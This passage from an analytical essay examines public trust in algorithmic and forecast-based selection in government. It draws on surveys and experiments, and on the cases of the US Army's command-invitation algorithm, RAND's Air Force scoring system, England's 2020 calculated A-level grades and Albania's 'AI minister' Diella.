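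Pickering and colleagues' wording is not neutral either, and it probably biases answers in the opposite direction. Their question about assistance describes the decisions as "better". Their question about delegation mentions no improvement and refers to robots, which may sound more alarming than software. These differences may explain some of the gap between their two averages. To measure the effect of wording, researchers would have to give the different questions to random halves of one sample.

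Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, cited the 2021 poll in June 2026 as evidence of broad public support for bringing AI into politics (Interaksyon, *Could AI replace politicians*, 2026). Lechterman does not want AI to replace politicians and recommends tools that strengthen human judgement.

### Working for an algorithm

Most people who answer these surveys have never knowingly had an algorithm decide anything important about them, and their opinions might change if one did. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this in a field experiment with more than 1,500 workers, summarised in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026). They randomly chose whether a human manager or an algorithmic one assigned each worker's tasks. Weeks later, they asked the workers about using AI in areas of public policy such as policing, welfare and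 education.

Having an algorithm as a boss significantly affected the workers' satisfaction and performance, but it did not change their views about AI in government, whether the experience was good or bad. Reading expert commentary on AI's likely effects on society did change their opinions, even when it contradicted their earlier beliefs, and the difference was still significant several days later. Sceptics who read about benefits such as accuracy and consistency became more supportive, while workers who read about risks such as racial bias became less supportive.

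This result complicates the idea of failure by success. Wuttke and colleagues expect wider use of AI to make people more aware of its problems. Margalit and Raviv's result suggests that use alone may not do this, at least when people encounter AI at work, and that opinion would turn after someone published an account of what had gone wrong. A tax office could then keep the public's trust through years of depending on AI and lose much of it in the week of a scandal.

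It also bears on whether people will get used to choosing leaders by forecast, as they once got used to other methods. Firefighters might change their minds less after twenty years under captains chosen by forecast than after reading one convincing report on how those captains had performed. But a few weeks under an algorithmic manager is very different from a career in a fire department, and the workers may not have connected their tasks with welfare policy.

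### Accepting a decision that goes against you

An institution's legitimacy depends mostly on the people who do not get what they want, since those who do rarely object. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for people's willingness to accept an outcome as legitimate even though they preferred a different one. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) studied it in *AI and Collective Decisions* by ensuring that no participant got their preferred outcome.

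In one study, 181 Americans with work experience voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones. The decision always went against the participant's vote.

The researchers varied what happened before the decision. Some participants had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about their lives and opinions. Some saw a display that placed other interviewees along a line by how much an AI predicted they would support the proposal. They could open a person's profile, hear their voice and learn which experiences lay behind their view. Others did both, and the rest only voted and saw the result.

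The display made the bigger difference. People who used it trusted the decision more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they better understood how it was made, by 0.77. They were also somewhat more willing to abide by it, by 0.34, though that estimate is uncertain and could be close to zero. Their support for the policies themselves did not measurably change, so the display had not raised trust simply by changing their minds about the policies.

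Being interviewed made people feel more heard but did not clearly raise their trust. The display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations among interviewed participants. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and were more resentful when they lost. If that is right, giving candidates a longer hearing before an override could make matters worse.

In follow-up interviews, participants asked above all for reasons and for some view of how others had voted. One objected to the explanation that a proposal passed because most people supported it, saying, "That's not a reason." Another admitted to feeling heard when the vote went their way and ignored when it did not. AI never made the final decision in this experiment, and several participants did not want it to, though they were happy for it to gather and summarise opinions.

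To make every participant lose, the researchers fixed the results beforehand and chose the displayed profiles so that the crowd appeared to oppose each participant. People therefore came to trust a vote that had not counted their votes. This was a reasonable way to study losing, and the participants' trust was real, but perceived legitimacy rose without any normative legitimacy. A commission that displayed its reasons well might similarly reconcile firefighters to an appointment it had no power to make.

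Based on the experiment, an explanation seems most likely to help the candidate at the top of the list. Wuttke and colleagues likewise found that keeping the criteria secret did about as much damage as allowing no appeal.

Losers' consent applies only partly here. A party that accepts an election loss accepts rules that happened to work against it. The first candidate, however, won under the rules, and an override means asking that person to accept that the rules will not apply this time. None of the participants in this experiment was in that position, as far as they knew.

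### When a forecast contradicts a rule

None of these studies showed people an accurate forecast that contradicted the choice a rule would make. In the UK experiment, officials and AI applied the tax and welfare rules to the same cases, and the AI's advantage was efficiency. The German participants compared procedures without learning whether the procedures would lead to different budgets or sites. Pickering and colleagues, König and IE University asked about AI in general rather than about any specific decision.

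The nearest evidence is about accuracy without any conflict. Pickering and colleagues cite a British experiment by Laszlo Horvath and others, who varied the features of AI-based public services. People supported a service more when it was highly accurate, transparent and easy to appeal against, and less when private companies were involved. Accuracy therefore matters to the public, as do the kinds of safeguard that supporters of authorising AI by law want to require. A town would normally have to buy its forecasts from a private supplier, which would tend to lower support.

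Accuracy might count for less once people have seen the forecast fail. Pickering and colleagues also cite research on "algorithm aversion" by Berkeley Dietvorst and others, which found that people often rejected even very accurate algorithms after seeing them make a mistake. But Lünich and colleagues report a study in which human mistakes reduced legitimacy more than algorithmic ones did. The disagreement matters for promotions because even a good forecast will sometimes pick the worse of two captains.

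Existing studies do not separate at least two reasons people may dislike an AI's decision: they may object to the algorithm or to the loss of a procedure they had counted on. To separate these, researchers could describe a department that promoted the fourth name on its list, telling some participants that the choice was based on a forecast and others that it was based on the fire chief's personal judgement. If both reasons provoked the same anger, the objection would be to breaking the rule. Researchers could then tell some participants that the law allowed the choice, to test whether authorisation removes the objection.

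The surveys and experiments also cannot show how much accuracy it would take to make up for a broken rule. To test that, an experiment would have to vary the forecast's odds, because participants might be unmoved by a 54% chance that the fourth candidate would be the better captain and feel differently at 90%. It would also have to include firefighters, whose obedience the captain needs. The existing studies mostly used the general public, who lose nothing if a stranger misses a promotion, and an average over the whole population could hide firefighters' objections.

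Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies and found that nearly 60% were surveys and about 12% were survey experiments. Even a well-designed survey experiment would have a built-in bias in favour of the forecast, because researchers could tell participants that the fourth candidate really would have been the better captain, which no real town can know.

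## Official selection systems that already use predictions

Some governments have already put statistical models into real selection procedures, or announced that they would. The table compares four such systems.

| System | How selection worked before | What the model estimates | Who authorised it | Who can correct a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army invitations to compete for command | Boards of officers read files | The score a human reader would give an evaluation | The Army's personnel command | Career managers and the commanding general |
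| RAND's scoring system for the US Air Force | Promotion boards read files | Whether a board would promote someone | Nobody, as a way of deciding; RAND offers it as an aid | The board, which still decides |
| England's school grades in 2020 | Pupils sat examinations | The grades pupils would have got | The education secretary, by a direction to the exam regulator | Schools, on narrow grounds |
| Albania's "AI minister", Diella | Officials applied procurement law | Nothing so far | The prime minister, under a presidential decree | Bidders, through ordinary appeals |

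### Inviting officers to compete for command

A US Army officer who wants to command a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, first needs an invitation to the Command Assessment Program. Candidates spend five days on cognitive, physical, written and spoken tests, and a panel of senior leaders then reviews their records and ranks them. Eight boards of officers used to decide whom to invite, which took six to eight weeks, according to an Army release on DVIDS, the US military's media service. In July 2023 the Army's Human Resources Command used a machine-learning algorithm to produce the list in less than 18 hours, and invited about as many officers as before.

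DefenseScoop's *How the Army built an algorithm to generate invitations* reports that the Army's data scientists trained a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, on about 300,000 past evaluations to predict the score a human reader would give each one. They used the three parts of an evaluation that board members mainly look at: the senior rater's short written assessment, and the boxes that the rater and senior rater each tick to compare the officer with others. The team preferred this fairly simple model to more complex ones because it was about as accurate and they could see why it gave a particular score.

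In Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's terms, this is imitation of past human judgement, not predictive optimisation. The model scored 96.4% of evaluations to within half a point of the human score. That figure measures agreement with people who read files, and calculating it required no data on how well any officer had commanded a battalion.

Agreement is also less complete for a whole file than for one evaluation. Suppose an officer has ten evaluations and the larger errors fall at random. The chance that at least one of the ten is off by more than half a point is

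1 − 0.964¹⁰ ≈ 0.31

Most of these errors would make no difference, because most files are not close to the cut-off. But the errors that mattered most were not random. In one year the algorithm wrongly left out more than 30 officers, whom the Army then had to invite by hand. Task & Purpose's *Army promotion boards will use AI to ‘augment’ selection process* reports that Major General Hope Rampy, who heads the command, blamed the wording that raters use in evaluations for certain branches, in this case military intelligence. The developers had not trained the model on officers' branches, but the way a branch's members write still gave it information about the branch.

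The same could happen with race and sex, which the developers also excluded from training and used only to check the results. Colonel Kristin Saling, who led the project, told DefenseScoop that women and minority officers tended to have weaker files than white men. This may be partly because many white men serve in the infantry and armour, but the Army had not yet studied how much of the gap that explained. A model that imitates the boards will reproduce the gap whatever its cause.

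Rampy said that retraining the model each year had reduced wrongful exclusions to fewer than five annually, according to MeriTalk. Both counts include only officers whom somebody noticed, so they omit anyone whom the algorithm scored too low and no manager regarded as promising. The Army has not published a count of the officers its old boards wrongly left out, so 30 may be better or worse than before. Saling said that when the model and a human reader disagreed sharply, the reader had sometimes missed something or been too harsh.

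In the first year, the team ran the algorithm on a Thursday night, the branches checked the ranked list the next morning, and the general had it by about two in the afternoon. The branches had only a few hours to check work that used to take weeks, and Niu would expect approval to become a formality in these conditions. They still made just over a dozen substitutions, so approval had not yet become a formality. Only managers could make substitutions, so an officer left off the list had to rely on a manager noticing. Neither the Army's release nor its officials' interviews describe any way for the officer to appeal. By contrast, the first candidate on an Illinois promotion list can file a grievance.

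The command could automate the invitations without new legislation, but Congress regulates promotion boards by statute, as MyBaseGuide points out. Colonel Tom Malejko, who built the algorithm, said the Army would need additional authority from Congress before using AI on officer promotions. The Army therefore began a pilot with noncommissioned officers (enlisted leaders such as sergeants), which it announced in autumn 2025. Their boards have to give a merit score even to soldiers with no realistic chance of promotion, and the Army wants software to remove those soldiers from the pool before the boards score it.

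As the Army describes it, this screen does two different tasks. One is checking that a soldier has attended a required course, which means coding an existing rule, and a soldier can prove an error by producing the certificate. The other is removing people who are "not really competitive", which requires a judgement about how they compare with others that a soldier has no document to refute. Malejko said people would be able to override the computer at every step.

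Little is known about whether officers trust the algorithm, and the Army has not published any survey of their opinions. Malejko said that being able to look inside the model helped win over senior leaders, but those leaders are not among the people it can exclude.

The Air Force has gone less far. Military Times (2026) reported in May that the service was experimenting with AI in its officer promotion boards. Chief Master Sergeant David Wolfe, its most senior enlisted leader, said the Air Force was "not letting AI pick" officers but automating background work so that board members could easily see the important facts. He gave no results. Under the earlier classification, this use of AI counts as advice, although software that makes some facts easier to see than others can influence a board considerably without recommending anyone.

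### Models trained on promotion boards

The research organisation RAND has developed a system for the Air Force that goes further by estimating whether someone will be promoted. The work began with a trial, which *Can Artificial Intelligence Help Improve Air Force Talent Management?* (Schulker, Lim and colleagues, 2021) presented as a worked example for policymakers. Such a system needs many written performance reports, along with "outcome labels" that identify for the algorithm which reports describe the best officers.

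The choice of label determines what the model predicts. Schulker, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *The Personnel Records Scoring System*, used the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotion to lieutenant colonel and colonel, and the scores given by boards that select officers for further education. If *x* stands for the words in an officer's reports, the promotion model estimates

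P(board promotes the officer | *x*)

A perfect result would mean only that the model always predicted the board's decision correctly, because this expression does not include later performance. If boards always gave too much credit for a prestigious posting, a model without any error would do the same, and correcting the boards' mistake would lower its measured accuracy.

The system might still choose better officers than a board does. It learns what many boards had in common, which leaves out the effects of one board's fatigue or one member's grudge. If boards judge well on average, a system that applies their shared judgment consistently could choose better than they do. Testing this would require data on how officers performed after promotion, including some whom the boards would have rejected. RAND's accuracy figures cannot settle the question because they compare predictions with career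 decisions.

One finding was that simple models that checked only whether certain key terms were present did about as well as deep learning, and expert raters recognised the terms. Legislators might therefore be able to replace a complex model with a published formula. The Air Force could publish the terms and their weights so that every officer could check a score. But raters would also learn which phrases to include, and the phrases would soon stop distinguishing strong officers from weak ones. A formula based on years of service avoids this problem because superiors cannot change how long an officer has served.

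Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System*, extended the system to enlisted personnel and found that combining the reports with structured personnel data gave the best predictions. They recommend that the Air Force use it as a decision aid, and describe it as an objective benchmark against which to compare raters' actual decisions. It is objective in that it treats every record the same way, but it reflects the decisions of earlier boards. A board that departs from it may be biased, or may have noticed that the job has changed. If boards start to follow the benchmark, the next version will be trained partly on decisions that the system influenced.

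If a fire department trained such a system on its past promotions, the model would mostly learn to predict the promotion list, because past commissions had to promote whoever ranked first on it. To get a forecast that could differ from the list for a good reason, the department would need to train the model on how captains had performed.

RAND's 2021 report warned that worries about privacy, fairness and explanation are greatest when a system makes decisions that alter careers. It advised treating AI as a way to enable better policies, not as a substitute for human decisions.

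### England's grades in 2020

Pupils in England take A-level examinations at about 18, and universities usually make offers that depend on the results. In March 2020 ministers cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to arrange for pupils to receive calculated grades. He also asked Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years, as far as possible. The calculated grades were forecasts that replaced the cancelled exams, so they did not override anyone's result.

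Ofqual described the method in the interim technical report it published that August. For every subject, schools submitted the grade that each pupil would most probably have achieved, known as the centre assessment grade. They also ranked the pupils within each grade. Ofqual's model then estimated what share of a school's pupils in that subject should receive each grade:

*P* = *c* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

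Here *c* is the share of the school's pupils who got the grade in recent years. The terms *q* and *p* are the shares predicted from pupils' earlier exam results and national patterns, for this year's class and the previous classes respectively. The difference between them adjusts for a class that is stronger or weaker than its predecessors. The term *r* is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results were available.

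Suppose 5% of a school's history pupils got the top grade, A\*, in recent years. National patterns predict 8% for this year's class and 6% for the earlier ones, and earlier results are available for every pupil. The formula gives 5 + (8 − 6) = 7%, or about two pupils in a class of 30. The two pupils whom teachers ranked highest would get an A\*, and the third would get an A, however good that pupil was, unless Ofqual's adjustments to keep national standards in line changed the grades.

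The model therefore estimated how well a class would do, and teachers' rankings set each pupil's place in it. No pupil could improve the school's record from 2019. The complaint that a forecast judges people by how others with similar records turned out is much stronger here, because the others had simply attended the same school.

The method also treated small classes differently, because statistics about a handful of pupils are unreliable. Ofqual used teachers' grades for the smallest classes, a mixture of teachers' grades and the model for somewhat larger ones, and the model alone for classes of more than about 15 pupils. Teachers' grades were generous, so pupils in small classes gained. Small classes are more common in private schools, so the exception looked like favouritism. The share of A-levels graded A or A\* rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools and by 2.0 in comprehensive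 schools.

Ofqual tested the approach by calculating grades for 2019 and comparing them with the real ones. No teacher rankings existed for that year, so Ofqual ranked pupils by their actual examination marks. That made the test easier than the task in 2020, when teachers had to rank pupils without examination marks.

Pupils received their grades on 13 August. The model had lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that schools submitted, about 280,000 in all. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three, and raised only 2.2%. Ofqual had a reason to lower grades, since the schools' grades would have put about 38% of entries at A or A\*, compared with about a quarter in 2019. But no one can tell from a correct national total which pupils' teachers had been too generous.

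Pupils who thought their grade was wrong could not appeal themselves. Only their school could, mainly on the grounds that somebody had used the wrong data or that earlier classes were a poor guide to this one. Pupils could not have their teachers' ranking reviewed on appeal. Two days before the results, the government promised that pupils could use marks from mock examinations in appeals. Ofqual published the conditions for doing so on 15 August and withdrew them the same day. Ofqual maintained that the grades were not automated decisions under data protection law, because teachers and examination board staff had taken part. The SCHUFA judgment three years later made that kind of argument harder to defend.

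Pupils protested outside the education ministry, and some had already lost university places. On 17 August, four days after the results, Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades and gave pupils the grade their school had submitted, unless the calculated one was higher. GCSE pupils, who are mostly 16, were graded the same way later that week. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged that the original approach had caused anguish and damaged public confidence.

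The replacement grades were also predictions, since teachers submitted the grade each pupil would probably have got. The protests therefore do not show that people object to being judged by forecasts as such, because they accepted forecasts from teachers who knew the pupils. Those forecasts were also more generous, and because pupils kept whichever grade was higher, the change lowered nobody's grade. Pupils may have cared about being judged as individuals or about getting the grades they had hoped for, and the reversal gave them both.

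### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced an AI-generated cabinet member called Diella. Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption* reported that Diella would "manage and award all public tenders". Tenders are a common source of corruption, and Rama promised to make them completely incorruptible. The government did not explain what human oversight there would be.

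Legally, Diella was never a minister. The Albanian Government's list of the new cabinet does not include Diella among the ministers, but makes Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for setting up and running a "virtual Ministry of Artificial Intelligence Diella". The president's office said that the decree assigned the prime minister a specific function, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the 'Virtual Minister' Be Carried Out?* The avatar's video message to parliament included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." However, DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every member of the cabinet to be a natural person.

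Opposition members banged on their desks and the debate ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that the cabinet's programme then passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber while the opposition boycotted the vote. This vote is a form of authorisation, but it does not establish how software may judge a bid or what a losing firm may demand to know.

Several critics assumed the system would have the role that was announced. An opinion article in Ara (2025) criticised the appointment as digital technocracy, in which developers take over decisions that belong to politics. Kayser-Bril, in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, noted that the system was not really part of the government, but warned that it could make corruption easier. An official who wants to favour a company normally has to collude with people who might talk. If a system that nobody can audit picked the winning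 companies, somebody could alter its code or training data without leaving a trace.

Diella has so far made no decisions that could be corrupted. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Shehu (2026) reports in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* that it was still a chatbot in February 2026. The article covers a lawsuit against the government by the actor Anila Bisha, who says her contract allowed the use of her face and voice for the website's assistant for one year, but not for a minister. The government rejects the claim.

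Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the director and deputy director face charges, that nobody had been indicted by August, and that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders. Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. If they are right, at least one bidder could not safely use his right to appeal, and better software would not have helped him. By Diella's first anniversary in September, most news about it concerned the investigation, as in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026).

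The government has since described a more modest role for Diella. Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026, according to Kosova.Today's *Rama luan kartën e inteligjencës artificiale* (2026). Under the plan, Diella would collect information about each bidder from more than 40 public registers, so firms would no longer have to gather certificates themselves. It would also supervise the drafting of technical specifications, the calculation of price ceilings and the evaluation of bids. Rama said that work on the new electronic system was about to start. The government's account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that humans will still make the decisions. It also describes the model as shifting the focus of procurement from procedures to results, which is close to the argument that better results justify deference.

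Reports differ on when the economy minister expects AI to be used in procurement. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the minister aims to introduce it by autumn of the following year. A headline of 7 October 2026 in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports the same minister as saying that it would begin that autumn. Fourteen months after the announcement, there was no sign that Diella had awarded a tender or predicted how any bidder would perform.

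### Authority given beforehand

England is the hardest case for the view that rules can authorise a forecast. Williamson had the legal power to issue the direction and published it months before the results. Ofqual consulted the public in April and received more than 12,000 responses. The system still lasted only four days, so a proper authority's approval does not guarantee that people will accept the outcome.

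A supporter of that view can reply that England met only part of the standard. The government changed the basis of grades after pupils had spent almost two years preparing for examinations, Ofqual released the full method only on results day, and pupils could not appeal their grades themselves. This is a fair reply, but the missing conditions are hard to meet in an emergency, when governments are most tempted to use a forecast. England's case also does not show that meeting them would have been enough, because almost two in five grades would still have been lowered.

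The US Army met the first condition more fully, because it used its model where it already had the power to decide and held back where Congress had set the procedure. Its list provoked no public revolt, but only a few hundred careers were at stake at a time, and officers who miss an invitation cannot easily protest in the street. The lack of revolt may mean that officers accepted the list, or only that those who missed out did not know why.

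In Albania, by contrast, Rama announced that Diella would award tenders when no law yet described how. The dispute that followed concerned the constitution and the prime minister's power. Diella had not yet used a forecast to choose anyone, so the dispute is evidence about a claim to authority, not about prediction.

None of the four cases shows how much the prediction itself affected trust, because other things changed at the same time. In England, pupils faced a pandemic, cancelled exams, lower grades, lost university places and a closed appeal route within a few months. They might have been just as angry if a committee of examiners had lowered the same 39% of grades for the same reasons.

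Albania will pose a similar problem if Diella is ever put into use. Rama said in November that contracts awarded without a competition had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest year, before AI had any part in them. Any further improvement could be due to the software, the new purchasing body or reforms already under way for EU membership.

Officials in these cases also did not pass over anyone whom a fixed rule had already selected. The Army's boards exercised judgement, and England had no examination results to set aside. A fire commission that appointed the fourth person on its list would be doing something none of these governments tried.
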